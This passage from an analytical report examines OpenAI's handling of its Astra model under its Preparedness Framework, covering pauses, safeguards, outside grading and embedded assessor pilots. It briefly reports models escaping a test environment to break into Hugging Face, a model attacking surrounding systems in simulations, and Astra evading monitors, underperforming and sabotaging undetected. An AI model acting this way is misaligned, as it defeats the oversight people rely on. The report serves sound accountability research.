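The two-week pause got the most attention. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called it the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. In its 1 September post, OpenAI tied the pause to the Hugging Face incident, though it is easily mistaken for the halt that version 2 requires at Critical. Forlini also reported on 18 August that OpenAI had already determined that Astra was Critical, but in its post that day, OpenAI said only that Astra *may* meet the threshold.

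OpenAI first responded to Astra's abilities in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company moved Astra into more isolated environments, strengthened the protection of its weights, and began monitoring it whenever it worked as an agent. Only work that met the new controls could continue. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI would "slow down" Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, although version 2 of the framework uses the word "halt".

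Whether OpenAI broke that rule depends partly on when it took effect. In February, OpenAI had treated a model as High because it couldn't rule High out. If the same caution applies to Critical, the halt was due on 7 August, and some Astra training continued after that date. If the rule applies only to a confirmed finding, the halt was due on 1 September. By then, OpenAI had already restarted the large run for future versions of Astra. OpenAI did not announce a general halt on either date.

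OpenAI's best defense is that the halt lasts only until it has specified a Critical standard, and it had specified at least some safeguards by 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation from the internet and a monitoring system that aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. The company estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. A company that only wanted to appear compliant would probably not have accepted the added expense and possible interruptions.

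Version 2 says "specified", not "published", so OpenAI may have had a complete standard in internal documents. Publicly, it described individual measures, and on 1 September it said they had to guard against both attackers misusing Astra and unauthorized actions by Astra itself. Version 2 lists security controls for High models, but OpenAI did not publish an equivalent list for Critical models or say how well each measure had to work. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI had met the condition for resuming before it restarted the large run. Based on public information, it paused selectively, which the instruction permits only if the standard already exists.

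### OpenAI's case for releasing it

OpenAI's argument for releasing Astra relies on several layers of protection. To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably. In its jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also placed stricter limits on accounts it considered risky, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. The argument depends on these other layers because Astra failed to refuse about one in twelve forbidden requests in the tests. As with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI published the result but not the score it would have considered too low.

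OpenAI relied on training and monitoring to guard against unauthorized actions by Astra itself. It built a simulation around the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the July incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the runs, and Astra in none. Based on later tests, OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and it says that Astra's are stronger. This is encouraging for use by customers, but the models had escaped from a test environment, not a public product.

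The evidence on monitoring is more mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, disclosed that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests, and sometimes complete sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI stressed that testers had asked for evasion in most of these cases, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules. But OpenAI had presented monitoring as the protection in case Astra's training failed, so weaker monitoring makes the case depend more on that training having worked.

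The posts from 7 August to 3 September give OpenAI's conclusion that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, in the words of version 2, and much of the evidence for it. None of them reports what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether the board reviewed the decision.

### The update that had not arrived

OpenAI had expected, though not promised, to update the framework before any model reached Critical. The update mattered because version 2 leaves the Critical safeguards for later. The company announced the revision on 18 August and said the new framework would cover training and deployment together, but gave no date for it. OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 edition two weeks later, when it confirmed that Astra was Critical.

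The speed of events partly excuses OpenAI. It reached its first conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, and rewriting the framework during an emergency might have made it worse. But OpenAI had been planning for High models since before February, when it promised to clarify its rules on internal use. It could also have delayed the release until the new edition was ready.

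On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from research through to release. No successor to version 2 seems to have appeared by early December. The sentence that OpenAI called ambiguous in February was apparently still in force three months after the release of a Critical model.

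## What outside assessors concluded

OpenAI easily satisfies assessors on whether it has published a framework. They rate the text as mediocre, though among the best in the industry. They have also asked whether outsiders can tell if OpenAI follows the framework, and outsiders have had little evidence to judge by.

### Whether OpenAI published a framework

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online list of company frameworks, includes OpenAI's among the twelve published. When METR compiled the list, six of the other eight Seoul signatories had published nothing, IBM had summarized its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR warns that including a document is not an endorsement of it.

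The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies, found that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had no framework in July 2026, more than two years after signing the pledge.

In its Seoul Commitment Tracker, announced nine days after the February 2025 deadline, the Midas Project (2025) graded the sixteen original signatories on how well they had kept their promises. Ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge, and six companies received an F. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-, so OpenAI's was no higher. The group found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, and named OpenAI as an example. It also credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks, including biological weapons, hacking, models that act autonomously and models that deceive their developers.

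The Midas Project graded the beta of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, two months before version 2 came out. Some of its praise is out of date because version 2 has no High or Critical level for autonomy. Its complaint about vague thresholds remains relevant, as the July 2026 dispute over the Critical level showed.

### How good the text is

SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, has examined the wording in the most detail. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. For each company and criterion, the researchers published a score, quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

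Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since older industries have had decades of practice. They therefore also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of its peers on every criterion. Because different companies did best on different criteria, this score was higher than any single company's. For the twelve frameworks it was 54%, three times the median. It is hard to argue that better frameworks are impossible, because at least one company had already written down each of the commitments behind that figure.

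The criteria on thresholds are the closest to the Seoul pledge. The researchers want a company to first state its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It should then set two measurable thresholds, one for the danger and one for the safeguards. If a model reaches the danger threshold, the safeguards must reach theirs, and if they can't, the company should pause.

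In the Alder example, the developer had to cut the imaginary model's added risk from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 100,000. The safeguards must therefore stop at least 90% of dangerous attempts, and a careful company might require 95% to leave a margin for error. An outsider could dispute any of these figures, but could also check whether the company had kept to them.

OpenAI has published its danger thresholds, but not a numerical risk tolerance or the thresholds for its safeguards. Such gaps are common. All twelve companies assessed scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. A company that copied its peers' best practices would reach only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest figure for any of the four subjects.

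OpenAI has less excuse on governance, where the same exercise gives 75%, against a median of 20%. Only Anthropic describes in detail an executive whose job is to oversee risk. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 at least mention a similar role, but OpenAI does not.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure documents and may not reflect what companies do. They also checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and had to use their own judgment. A company could score well with a thorough framework that it ignores, or lose marks for good practice that it never wrote down. For example, OpenAI's published detection rates for the GPT-5.3-Codex monitor would earn no marks in this kind of assessment.

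Overall, they see current frameworks as more useful for helping companies improve their own risk management than for letting outsiders hold them to account. Vague wording could also matter legally, because a less specific commitment is harder to break. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

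The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, gives its evidence to a panel of seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who grade each company in six areas. In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, OpenAI got a C+ for its safety framework, the same grade as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In July 2026 it got another C+, while Anthropic rose to a B- and Google DeepMind fell to a C. OpenAI's overall score fell only slightly, from 2.31 to 2.28 on a scale that runs to 4.3, but the institute lowered its overall grade from C+ to C.

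The reviewers in July praised OpenAI for testing a broad range of risks and for using outside testers. They objected that its leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group and that its requirements can change depending on what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute recommended abolishing the override, making the thresholds measurable and externally enforceable, and committing to notify the authorities when a model crosses one. It also recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before deploying a model broadly inside the company. OpenAI had disclosed that outside testers finished only after such use had been under way for some time. That disclosure counts in its favor, since no other company in the index explained how outside testing and internal use were related.

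The most damaging finding was that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near dangerous thresholds. Axios used it for the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). For OpenAI, "weakened" is fair. The reviewers cited the clause on competitors, which loosens the framework even if OpenAI never uses it. But "abandoned" would go too far, because version 2 still contains the instruction to halt at Critical. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the Hugging Face breach or how OpenAI applied that instruction to Astra.

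The institute is hardly neutral. Its chair, Max Tegmark, responded to the results by saying that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". The panel did the grading, but its reviewers could weight the evidence as they liked, and their individual grades are confidential. The pledge is one of the index's 37 indicators and has no grade of its own. It falls under information sharing, where OpenAI got a B-.

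These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because each assessor compared OpenAI's text with something different. SaferAI compared it with practice in older industries, the Midas Project with the promises made in Seoul, the institute's reviewers with their own idea of an adequate framework, and AI Lab Watch with the beta. All four found the framework too vague about its thresholds or about how well the safeguards must work. Because their standards differed so much, this shared criticism probably doesn't come from any one scoring method.

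### Whether outsiders can tell if OpenAI follows it

METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish, and asked how OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI had given the model extra training in biology and hacking to find out whether a malicious user could raise its capabilities to the High threshold. METR made seventeen recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine.

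One of METR's six most urgent recommendations was for OpenAI to set clear criteria for High, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests and was still rated below High, so the rating seemed to depend heavily on the fourth. OpenAI answered that it used "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, safeguards and more. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them.

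The two answers are compatible, since a company can set cutoff scores for its tests in advance and still use judgment in the final decision. But an outsider who hasn't seen the thresholds can't tell whether OpenAI applied them or changed them. METR suggested a compromise: a company could update its thresholds regularly but show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running any test that uses them.

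METR was also working under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its post. OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version, saying that drafts are confidential. The comparison was part of METR's discussion of the missing criteria. METR disclosed the edit and says its conclusions didn't change.

OpenAI argued in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that independent assessments help to confirm safety claims and protect against blind spots. However, most such assessments examine a model, which can pass every test even if its developer skipped much of its own procedure.

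In a third-party compliance review of OpenAI, reviewers would compare each requirement in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework with the company's internal records. They could check whether staff wrote a Safeguards Report before a release, whether each safeguard met its efficacy threshold, and what the Safety Advisory Group recommended. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic's framework with this kind of check on its procedures but mentions no equivalent at OpenAI.

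A compliance review could have settled some factual questions about Astra, such as whether OpenAI had specified a Critical standard before it restarted its large training run. It would be less useful where the text is vague. Reviewers of GPT-5.3-Codex would first have had to choose between OpenAI's reading of the rule on internal use and the Midas Project's. Where version 2 requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, reviewers could confirm that the advisory group had judged the safeguards sufficient, but not that it was right to do so.

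### The embedded assessors of November 2026

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations for a pilot. Two of them published their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes much of the rest.

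| Assessor | What it will examine | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |
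| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a second study, of OpenAI's monitors, has preliminary agreement | Chooses its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff and can request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |

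These assessors will see far more than earlier ones. Transluce, for example, can read models' unedited reasoning, records of past training runs and OpenAI's internal safety arguments. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which matters because the institute's reviewers had complained that developers' money limits the independence of outside testing. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted report.

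Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole program in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

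OpenAI told NPR in reply that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's promise but welcomes it because OpenAI chose credible assessors and acted voluntarily. He is least convinced by Goodfire's role, which he compares to contract work for OpenAI.

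As described, the four assignments examine how models behave and whether OpenAI's tests and monitors would detect bad behavior, not whether OpenAI follows the Preparedness Framework. They are still relevant to the pledge. If METR found serious problems that OpenAI's monitors had missed, it would be hard to argue that the residual risk was low enough. But the assessors could find every model well behaved without learning whether the Safety Advisory Group had reviewed it.

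The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. If Transluce finds a problem in a model like that one, it can tell the board's committee but not the public. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment and broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.
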